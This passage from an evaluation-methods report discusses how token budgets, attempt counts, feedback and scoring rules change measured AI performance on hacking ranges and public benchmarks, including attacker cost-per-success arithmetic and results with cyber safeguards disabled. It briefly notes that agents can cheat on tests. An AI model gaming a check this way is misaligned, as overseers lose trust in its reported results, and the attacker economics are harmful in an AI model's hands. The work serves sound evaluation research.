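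With 70 tasks and five attempts at each, two percentage points amount to 7 successes out of 350 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 2 to 12 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Showing that a curve has flattened is harder. Even if none of the 350 attempts first succeeded in the last doubling of the token budget, the true slope could plausibly be almost 3 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. A tester would need about 1,000 attempts without a late success to rule out a slope above 1 point. On a typical government test suite, a measured slope near zero therefore means only that the tester saw no sign of further growth.

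The slope at the cap also describes only budgets near the cap. A curve that is flat there can rise again at larger budgets, particularly if the remaining tasks are all long. It helps to check how the failed attempts ended. If the agent was still working in most of them when the tokens ran out, a larger budget might change the result even though the curve looks flat.

### Where larger budgets helped and where they did not

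McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI tested how far the hacking result extends to other fields. They ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public benchmarks. They also reused UK AISI's results on two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no model took all the tests under identical conditions.

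Every model in the main experiment used the same ReAct scaffold and high reasoning effort, with context compaction once the record passed 130,000 tokens. Each task had ten attempts, five with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five without. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the gain from a larger budget therefore comes from more guesses, especially on short questions.

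For the public benchmarks, the researchers compared the score at a budget typical of published tests with the score at their own higher cap. The typical budgets are approximate because published limits may be in output tokens, turns or hours. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Typical budget | Higher cap | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
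|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

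TerminalBench scores climbed nearly as steeply with budget as FrontierMath scores, but the TerminalBench budget rose by only about a third, so the raw gain was almost as small as on SWE-Bench Pro. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap, and so were all ten models on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the gain varied widely between models and, with only 12 tasks, a single problem is worth more than 8 points.

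More compute barely raised scores on HealthBench, where every model plateaued within 16,000 tokens. UK AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model answering a medical question without tools has no comparable way to find out that it is wrong. This would also explain why larger budgets help so much on hacking tasks, where a failed exploit gives immediate feedback.

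SWE-Bench Pro lets agents run code but still showed little growth, apparently because agents rarely reached the token cap. When agents received feedback, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens, while 31% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer and the scaffold stopped it. On TerminalBench, 13% of attempts ran out of tokens, more than a third of all failures. A higher cap could not have helped most of the failed software repairs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have. More generally, McFadyen and colleagues describe weak growth as a property of their protocol.

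In its own summary of the research, UK AISI reports that a larger budget raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, while the paper reports gains of 1.3 points and 0.3 points on the same two software benchmarks. The figures differ because they start from different budgets. The 25% figure covers the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper starts from the top of the range of published budgets, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, so it leaves out most of the earlier growth. For SWE-Bench Pro, the two token ranges do not overlap. It is unclear whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score.

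Both figures can be right, but they give very different impressions of how much the budget matters. A claim about a gain from extra compute should state both the starting and the final budget. But of the 61 benchmark papers, model documents, leaderboards and similar sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 did not disclose a token limit.

The study also helps explain why newer models benefit more from large budgets. It separates three kinds of improvement: solving tasks that earlier models could not, solving tasks more consistently, and solving them with fewer tokens. A task counted as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded, which excludes most lucky guesses. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more consistent on five, but they used fewer tokens on only four. Much of the progress was on hard tasks, which are the ones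 that a low token cap cuts off. However, UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### How the budget changes time horizons

The time horizon is especially sensitive to the token budget because it depends on success at long tasks. UK AISI estimated 80% time horizons for hacking tasks at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised one recent model's estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and those of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

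The horizon grew sevenfold when the budget grew twentyfold. If tokens were the only limit on the models, the horizon would have grown at least twentyfold under the power law described above. Something else must also limit them on long tasks, such as losing track of the plan or lacking a particular skill.

The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour one. In May 2026 the longest task in UK AISI's narrow suite would have taken an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. The institute had also timed only a few experts on the suite's six longest tasks. It is safer to conclude that the horizon is many hours longer at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million than to rely on the exact number.

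The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be progressing. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If steepness here means the rate of doubling, a horizon that doubles every four months at the lower budget would double every two and a half months at the higher one. Two institutes that tested the same models on the same tasks with different budgets could therefore disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

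UK AISI nonetheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its easier hacking tasks so that it can compare new models with older ones. Every result in that series uses the same limit, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2022. A higher limit would break the series unless the institute reran every old model, and some may no longer be available. For harder tasks, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* uses a separate series that has a limit of 50 million tokens and begins with models from August 2025.

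Even the low cap of 2.5 million tokens no longer holds scores down enough to measure the newest models' horizons well. Under this cap, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came so close to a perfect score on the longest tasks that UK AISI could not put a firm upper limit on their horizons. Longer tasks are a better remedy than a lower cap, which would reduce scores but mostly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

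### The cyber range "The Last Ones"

A token budget is more likely to limit an agent on a cyber range than on a set of short exercises, because the agent must complete one long attack in a single run. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the range "The Last Ones". The first study to use it set limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens and found no plateau in performance.

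Later results give a sense of how much the extra tokens help. In April 2026, UK AISI found that, with a limit of 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In later UK AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

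None of the models UK AISI had tested by July could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded zero completions at every budget up to the cap, which someone might have mistaken for a plateau. The average number of steps is more informative at low budgets because it shows progress even when an agent can't finish the attack.

By the slope measure, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed on this range were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have got stuck at steps it could not do, while the newer version of Mythos Preview apparently levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack. The earlier version was still improving at the limit, according to UK AISI, so even two versions of one model can need different budgets.

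The curves over this range can mislead, because not every run continued to the higher limit. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. If the five longer runs happened to start well, the average would jump at 10 million for reasons unrelated to compute. A tester can avoid this by drawing the whole curve from the runs that had the full budget and reporting the shorter runs separately.

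"The Last Ones" is no longer a good measure of the most capable models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes results on a harder range, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. Both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

### Choosing a budget by cost

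Runs with the same token budget can differ widely in cost. According to UK AISI, at the prices developers advertised in July 2026, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Opus gets further in a single run, but either model could be more useful to someone with $1,000 to spend.

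Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that takes account of price. Expected cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost an average of $3.81, so a success cost about $224. In a harder challenge, where the agent had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw, 4.16% of runs succeeded and each run cost an average of $40.18, or about $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, despite the low success rates.

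The same calculation can help a tester choose a budget. With a very low cap, almost no attempts succeed, so the tester uses many tokens per success. As the cap rises, more attempts succeed and the number of tokens per success falls. Eventually most of the agents still running are stuck, and the number rises again because the extra tokens are largely wasted. UK AISI and Irregular observed this pattern on their difficult challenges, and recommend looking for the cap that uses the fewest tokens per success.

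Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, tokens cost $1 per million, and every attempt stops once it succeeds. The results might be as follows.

| Token cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | $198 | $99 |
| 10 million | 20 | $920 | $46 |
| 50 million | 25 | $4,020 | $161 |

A cap of 10 million tokens gives the lowest cost per success. Raising it to 50 million adds five successes for an extra $3,100, or $620 each. The lower cap is sensible for an attacker who can choose among many easy targets, because switching targets is better than continuing a slow attempt.

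A government that wants to know the limit of the model's ability should not stop there. The five late successes may come from tasks that no agent can solve in 10 million tokens, however many times it tries. Averaging over all the tasks hides this, so the tester should also calculate the cost for each hard task. The budget at the lowest point on the cost curve is reasonable for estimating the cost of a cheap attack, but often too low for testing whether an attack is possible at all. The slope at the cap is a better guide for that test. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" along similar lines.

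Beyond some point, starting a new attempt may also help more than extending the current one. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended tasks, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. A program could score every intermediate solution, so the researchers could track each agent's progress. All four kept improving up to the limit, but with diminishing returns.

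Liu and colleagues compared those returns with what an agent would gain from independent attempts. If one tester makes *n* attempts and another makes *m*, and all are equally likely to be best, the best of the *n* beats the best of the *m* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). A tester with ten times as many attempts would therefore win 10 times out of 11. Early in a run, several agents improved faster than this. By the largest budgets, every agent was improving more slowly than this in the results pooled across all tasks, so a new attempt would have been a better use of the tokens.

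The best point to restart varied between agents and tasks, so the result does not give a single token cap that suits all of them. The result also comes from tasks where any improvement counts. In a hacking test, an agent may need 30 million tokens before it has a result that counts, and restarting it at 10 million would discard its work.

Cost figures also have weaknesses. Prices fall, so a success that costs $500 today may cost $50 in a year. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. A skilled group may also have a cheaper or better scaffold than the tester. Cost matters less when a failed attempt would alert the target, because the attacker may get only one try. Defenders face different costs. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) point out in *Beyond Success Rate* that in day-to-day security work, every query and tool call uses up part of a limited budget.

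When no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, but the amount spent is still informative. Irregular recommends reporting that amount, including any money spent on tools or human help. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is much better evidence of a limit on the model's ability than one the tester abandoned after $2.

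## Counting attempts and giving feedback

A tester with a fixed budget can pay for one long attempt or many short ones. The tester must also decide how many answers the agent may submit during each attempt, and whether to tell the agent if an answer is correct. These choices can change a score by 25 points or more, yet reports often omit them. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 28 omitted the number of submissions allowed and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

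### Three reasons to repeat a task

A tester may repeat a task to reduce statistical noise. If two of five attempts succeed, the tester reports a success rate of 40%. As NIST explains, more attempts make this kind of estimate more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it.

A tester may instead count only the best attempt. The same five attempts then score 100%, and further attempts can never lower a task's score. A stricter tester might require every attempt to succeed, which would give 0%. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the manual for its testing software, Inspect, describes all of these rules.

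The agent may also make several submissions within one attempt. It retains its memory of earlier work, and the target stays in the state the agent left it in, so a second submission is usually a revision rather than a fresh try.

The names of software settings make these differences harder to see. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the "attempts" setting of Inspect's standard agent controls how many answers the agent may submit in one run. A separate setting, "epochs", controls the number of independent runs. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a guide to running the InterCode hacking exercises in Inspect, gives a default "max_attempts" of 3, but its published results come from one run per task. A reader could easily mistake these results for the best of three independent runs.

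The software can also get the counts wrong. In Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a set of hacking tasks, a task counts as solved if any of ten runs succeeds. A tester who changes the number of runs without restating that rule gets an average instead. Until a correction in May 2026, the software also used each challenge's limit on turns as its limit on submissions.

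Reruns can add attempts that nobody counts. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents faster, requires each attempt to restart both the environment and the agent's history, and allows a rerun to replace an attempt only if the infrastructure failed. Refusals and exhausted budgets still count as failures. A tester who reruns failures that the infrastructure didn't cause is in effect reporting the best of several attempts.

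### The chance of at least one success

The formula for pass@k comes from the chance of failing every time. An agent that solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5%, one attempt gives a 5% chance and ten give about 40%. Reaching 90% takes 45 attempts.

In practice the tester does not know *p*, and using the observed success rate in its place gives too low an answer on average, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of many tasks, all with a true success rate of 5%. The true chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 40%. About 60% of the tasks will show no success and get an estimate of zero. The higher estimates for the other tasks do not make up for this,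 and the average estimate is only 28%.

Chen and colleagues' estimator removes this bias. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, then:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. With one success in 20 attempts, half of the groups of ten leave out the success, so the estimated pass@10 is 50%. The estimate is noisy for a single task, but its average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true value.

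The estimator needs at least *k* attempts per task, so a tester with five attempts per task cannot use it for pass@10. Using more than *k* attempts reduces the variance of the estimate. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate values up to pass@100.

The attempts must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases run on a single program as *n*. Treating ten submissions from one attempt as ten attempts would be a similar mistake, because the agent remembers its earlier answers.

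The best settings can also depend on *k*. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100 samples. A higher temperature makes each sample a little worse but the samples more varied, which helps when only one has to work. A tester who tunes an agent for its average score may therefore understate its pass@k.

### Why an average cannot be converted into pass@k

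The pass@k of a benchmark is the average of its tasks' pass@k values, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. It depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, so two models with the same overall success rate can have different pass@k values.

| | Success rate on task A | Success rate on task B | Average | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
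| Model X | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Model Y | 20% | 0% | 10% | 45% |

With ten attempts, model X has a 65% chance of solving each task. Model Y has an 89% chance on task A but no chance on task B, which averages to 45%. For a given average single-attempt success rate, pass@k is highest when the model is equally likely to solve every task, so calculating pass@k from that average gives only an upper limit.

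Real results can fall far below that limit. OpenAI's 2021 Codex model solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 70.2%, but it would have solved practically all of them if it had been equally likely to solve every problem.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop computer tasks. The model averaged 87.2%, and counting its best result on each task raised this only to 88.0%, because it solved 44 tasks in nearly every run and never solved the other six.

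The two measures can also rank models differently. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model with a 20% chance on every task averages 20% but has a pass@10 of 89%. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* (2025) argues that pass@k often gives unstable and misleading rankings. Too few attempts can make it unstable, but in this example both rankings are correct, because one compares success per attempt and the other compares success within ten attempts. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task would let readers calculate either measure.

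### More submissions, with and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues' runs on five public benchmarks also show the effect of extra submissions. Half of the runs included feedback, and in these the scaffold ended the attempt at the first fully correct answer. In the other half, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. After any submission that didn't end the attempt, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. The table shows how much the success rate rose between the first submission and the last.

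| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

The gains without feedback came partly from the generous scoring rule, which gave an agent credit for a right answer even if it later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, they tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it.

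Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools for checking their answers. Some of that gain may come from guessing, even though the researchers left out multiple-choice questions so that agents could not try each option in turn.

SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback raised the eventual success rate by a statistically significant amount. Agents can run code on this benchmark, but perhaps the official tests covered cases they had not thought to check. On TerminalBench, the clearest effect of feedback was that agents needed fewer submissions to get most of the gain.

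The study did not compare the two conditions on hacking tasks, because UK AISI had collected those results only with feedback. The effect of feedback probably depends on the flag. If the flag is a long random string, as it could be in the web-server exercise, the agent has almost no chance of guessing it, and feedback mostly confirms what the agent already knows. In one 3CB task, the flag consists of the names of three users, some of whom may be hidden. An agent that has found two names could try likely ones for the third.

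More tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader accepts a share *f* of wrong answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *N* wrong answers is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With an error rate of 2%, the chance is 18% for ten wrong answers. The AI grader for Humanity's Last Exam accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models.

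A program that checks flags makes few such errors, but cheating has the same effect. An agent that cheats successfully in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100. When a single success decides the result, the tester should read the transcript of that attempt before counting it.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can use all its tokens on one run or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalysing their runs. To represent ten short runs, they counted a task as solved if any run found a correct answer within a tenth of the total budget.

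| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which short runs pulled ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

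Ten short runs did better than a single run on every benchmark at the full budget, but the two largest gains, on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, need some caution. Most unsuccessful runs on these two benchmarks ended early because the agent kept repeating its answer. A single run therefore left much of its budget unused, and ten runs could spend more of it.

The HealthBench gain probably also includes grading noise. The AI grader scored 17% of 271 checked answers too high by more than 0.2, on a scale where full marks are 1, and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. They do in an average, but when only the best result counts, a single grade that is too high can raise the score.

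On the other three benchmarks, where agents worked with files or ran code, short runs did better than long ones only at large budgets. Extra runs can help only if each run has enough tokens to get through the task. For the same reason, ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all fail to complete "The Last Ones".

Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run, although 12 tasks are too few to support a strong conclusion.

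### Matching the count to the threat

An attacker who can retry freely and recognise success needs only one attempt to work. For example, a criminal with a private copy of the target can fail unnoticed. Pass@k is the right measure for this threat, with *k* set by the number of attempts the attacker can afford. If each run costs $10 and has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who spends $450 on 45 runs has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

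Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the attempt that worked. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. But when the researchers chose a sample without using the tests, by taking the one to which the model had given the highest average probability, the choice was correct for only 44.5% of the problems. An attacker with 100 plausible plans and no way to test them would have similar difficulty choosing one that works.

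Hackers can often test whether an attempt worked, so telling the agent whether its answer is right is fairly realistic in hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning, where there may be no quick way to check an answer.

An attacker who gets only one try needs it to work, so the average success rate with one submission and no outside feedback is the better measure. Many real attacks fall between these extremes because each failure might alert the defender. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, fails and ends the campaign through detection with probability *d*, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is:

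*p* / (*p* + *d*)

If an agent has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection on each attempt, its chance of succeeding before it is detected is at most 20%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Without the risk of detection, its chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts (pass@45) is 90%.

The average success rate is again the right measure when an attacker has many targets. An attacker with a 5% success rate who tries each of 1,000 companies once can expect about 50 break-ins. But 1,000 attempts on a single company may all depend on the same flaw. If the company has fixed it, every attempt may fail, just as extra attempts never helped model Y with task B.

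A user who needs the agent to work every time has the opposite concern. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Researchers at Princeton University recommend several runs per task partly for this reason. They also point out that, of two models with the same average score, one may fail on the same tasks each time, which a user could plan around, while the other fails unpredictably.

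Real attackers also learn from their failures, but pass@k does not capture this because every attempt starts afresh. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tests agents that can carry lessons from one attempt to the next, while the environment resets each time. It reports the share of tasks solved within a fixed number of complete attempts. This is closer to how a real attacker works, and it could give a higher score than the same number of independent attempts.

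One set of runs can serve more than one of these purposes if the tester records every submission and its order. The first submission in each attempt comes before any feedback, so it gives an estimate of single-try performance. The estimate may be slightly low, because an agent that knows it can try again has less reason to check its first answer.

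## Measuring which settings matter: the 2025 joint exercise

Members of the Network have tested several of these settings on the same models and tasks. They published the first results of their third joint testing exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account the following January. UK AISI led the part on hacking, and Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The members wanted to improve their testing methods, not to rank models (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

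### Changing one setting at a time

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two openly released models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The models attempted the 40 tasks in Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The United States did not take part, but CAISI had written the version of Cybench and the agents that the testers used.

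All the testers began with the same baseline. Each model made ten attempts at each task, or 1,190 attempts in all, with tools for running shell commands (bash) and Python programs. The testers then changed one setting and kept the others constant.

| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15 |
| Token budget | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Prompt | Standard | Extra reasoning instructions; step-by-step reasoning with one example |
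| Tools | Bash and Python | No bash tools; no Python tool |
| Attempts | 10 | Other numbers, estimated from the ten |

The prompt variations ran at a temperature of 1.0, so the testers compared them with a second baseline at that temperature.

This design makes a change in the score easy to interpret. If the score falls after the tester removes the Python tool, the cause is either the missing tool or chance. For five settings with two values each, changing one at a time also takes only six sets of runs, while testing every combination would take 32.

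Because the design tests settings separately, it cannot detect those that matter only in combination. A larger token budget might help only if the prompt also tells the agent to keep trying. Testing the budget and the prompt separately would then show no effect from either, even though changing both would raise the score.

### What HiBayES can separate

A raw average mixes together the model, the difficulty of the tasks and the settings. To separate them, the members used a statistical method from UK AISI that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe in detail. It estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of success while taking account of the others. In simplified form, the version that best fitted the exercise's data was:

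log-odds of success = AI model + benchmark and task + temperature + token budget + prompt + tools + (AI model × temperature)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Working with log-odds keeps every predicted success rate between 0% and 100%. The same effect therefore changes the success rate by different amounts at different starting points. An effect of 0.5 raises a success rate of 50% to about 62%, but raises one of 10% only to about 15%. The last term allows temperature to affect the two AI models differently.

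The method is hierarchical because it groups tasks within benchmarks and lets related results inform each other. If a group has only a few results, its estimate moves towards the average of similar groups. Luettgau and colleagues call this partial pooling, and it reduces the risk of drawing strong conclusions from a few results that were good by chance.

The analysis has to account for repeated attempts at the same task. In Luettgau and colleagues' own test on GAIA's general-assistant questions, agents usually got the same result on every attempt at a task. If every task had a 50% success rate, only about one task in 500 would give the same result on all ten attempts. HiBayES can handle this pattern with a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. A simpler model would treat ten attempts at one task almost like attempts at ten separate tasks, and its error bars would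 be too narrow.

The method is also Bayesian, so it starts with an assumption about how large an effect is likely to be and updates it using the data. It produces a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true effect with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. For the main effects, the members assumed an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. An effect of 1 would raise a 50% success rate to 73%, so this assumption treats large effects as plausible and probably does not explain why the exercise found so few.

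On the GAIA test, more reasoning effort improved the results of OpenAI's o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but improved those of o1 only on easy and medium ones. An overall average would have hidden this difference, so it can help to analyze these factors separately.

The version in the joint exercise was less detailed. It estimated separate temperature effects for Model E and Model F, but apparently only one average effect for each change to the prompt, tools or budget. If removing a tool lowers one model's performance and barely affects the other's, the average effect may look small.

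Luettgau and colleagues argue that HiBayES can also provide evidence that two models perform equally well. They draw this conclusion if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is too generous when the intervals are wide. An interval of 45–55% lies inside one of 20–80%, but the true scores could still differ by 30 points. It is safer to estimate the difference itself and check whether every value in its interval is too small to matter. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) estimates differences directly by pairing each item's score in a full run with its score in a shortened one. Seah and colleagues report only that most settings had no significant effect, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

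### Prompts and tools

Neither new prompt helped. On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5% with the standard prompt, 62.0% with extra reasoning instructions and 62.8% with step-by-step reasoning and an example. Model F scored 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8%, respectively. Scores on Cybench were around 10% or lower with all three prompts.

HiBayES found no significant effect from the prompts, but the larger drops on Intercode may be real. Model F's score with the step-by-step prompt had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across the ten repetitions, which gives its average a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the baseline varied by the same amount, the drop of 5.7 points is 2.3 times its standard error. A similar calculation for Model E's drop with extra reasoning instructions gives 2.7 standard errors. These calculations cover only the noise from repeating the same 79 tasks, and picking the largest of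 several differences makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but they are still a reason not to assume that the prompts had no effect.

Removing a tool also had no significant effect on average, but Model E's score fell noticeably without the bash tools. Model F's score changed little whichever tool was removed.

The test was weaker than it sounds because the testers removed the agent's direct access to each tool but left the underlying software installed. Agents without the Python tool ran Python from the command line, and agents without the bash tools ran shell commands from inside Python programs. The prompts still listed the missing tools, and agents sometimes wasted turns trying to call them. The experiment therefore measured how well agents cope with a broken interface, and it provides little evidence about whether they could solve the tasks without Python or a command line at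 all.

The workarounds also used many more tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased total token use by 604 million for Model E and 372 million for Model F, or about 760,000 and 470,000 extra tokens per attempt over 790 attempts. A limit of 2.5 million tokens could accommodate much of this increase, but under a limit of 500,000, removing the tool might have lowered the score substantially.

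### Temperature

Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and it affected only one of the models. The exercise's report is inconsistent about which one. In the body of the report, HiBayES and two separate analyses all show the effect in Model E. On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. But the list of key findings describes a decline for Model F and little change for Model E, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this.

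The two labels are probably swapped in the summary, since the detailed results consistently point to Model E. A reader relying on the summary would therefore take care with the temperature setting for the wrong model.

It is less clear where Model E's decline begins. Seah and colleagues report that it did best at around 0.85 and 1.0, but also that its performance declined above 0.85. Across the whole range, the number of different tool messages in its Intercode runs rose by about 142%. The agent was apparently trying more approaches but succeeding less often.

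The difference between the models may also come from other sampling settings. Model F's sampling was limited to the 64 most likely next tokens, and to those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had neither limit. High temperatures make unlikely tokens more common, and Model F's limits would have removed many of them. A tester would have to repeat the comparison with the same limits on both models to find out whether Model E is inherently more sensitive to temperature.

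### Tokens and attempts

Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Seah and colleagues also used the same runs to estimate scores at smaller budgets. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. On Intercode, Model F succeeded in more than half of its attempts within 125,000 tokens, and the gains slowed considerably after about 150,000.

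Model E nevertheless ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, compared with 19% for Model F. The runs with 5 million tokens showed that Model E did not use the extra tokens productively, so these percentages alone could mislead a tester into thinking it needed a larger budget. In 55% of its attempts, Model E at some point restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row.

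Model F gave up early in about 40% of its failed baseline runs, while Model E did so in fewer than 10%. In one attempt, Model F wrote that the challenge was probably too difficult for its current skills.

The evidence on larger budgets has two weaknesses. There are no results for Model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens. The estimated curve also combines runs from both experiments, so any run stopped by the 2.5-million cap would count as a failure even at a simulated budget of 4 million. The curve may therefore look too flat above 2.5 million, and the direct comparison between the two sets of runs is better evidence.

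Repeating attempts mattered more. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E solved 39 (49%) in some attempts but not others, and Model F solved 45 (57%) inconsistently. On GAIA, by contrast, the models mostly solved a task in every attempt or in none. With a single attempt at each task, chance would have decided whether many of these Intercode tasks counted as solved. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

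They also found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Beyond five attempts, a tester may do better to spend money on more tasks than on more attempts.

### Faults in the test environment

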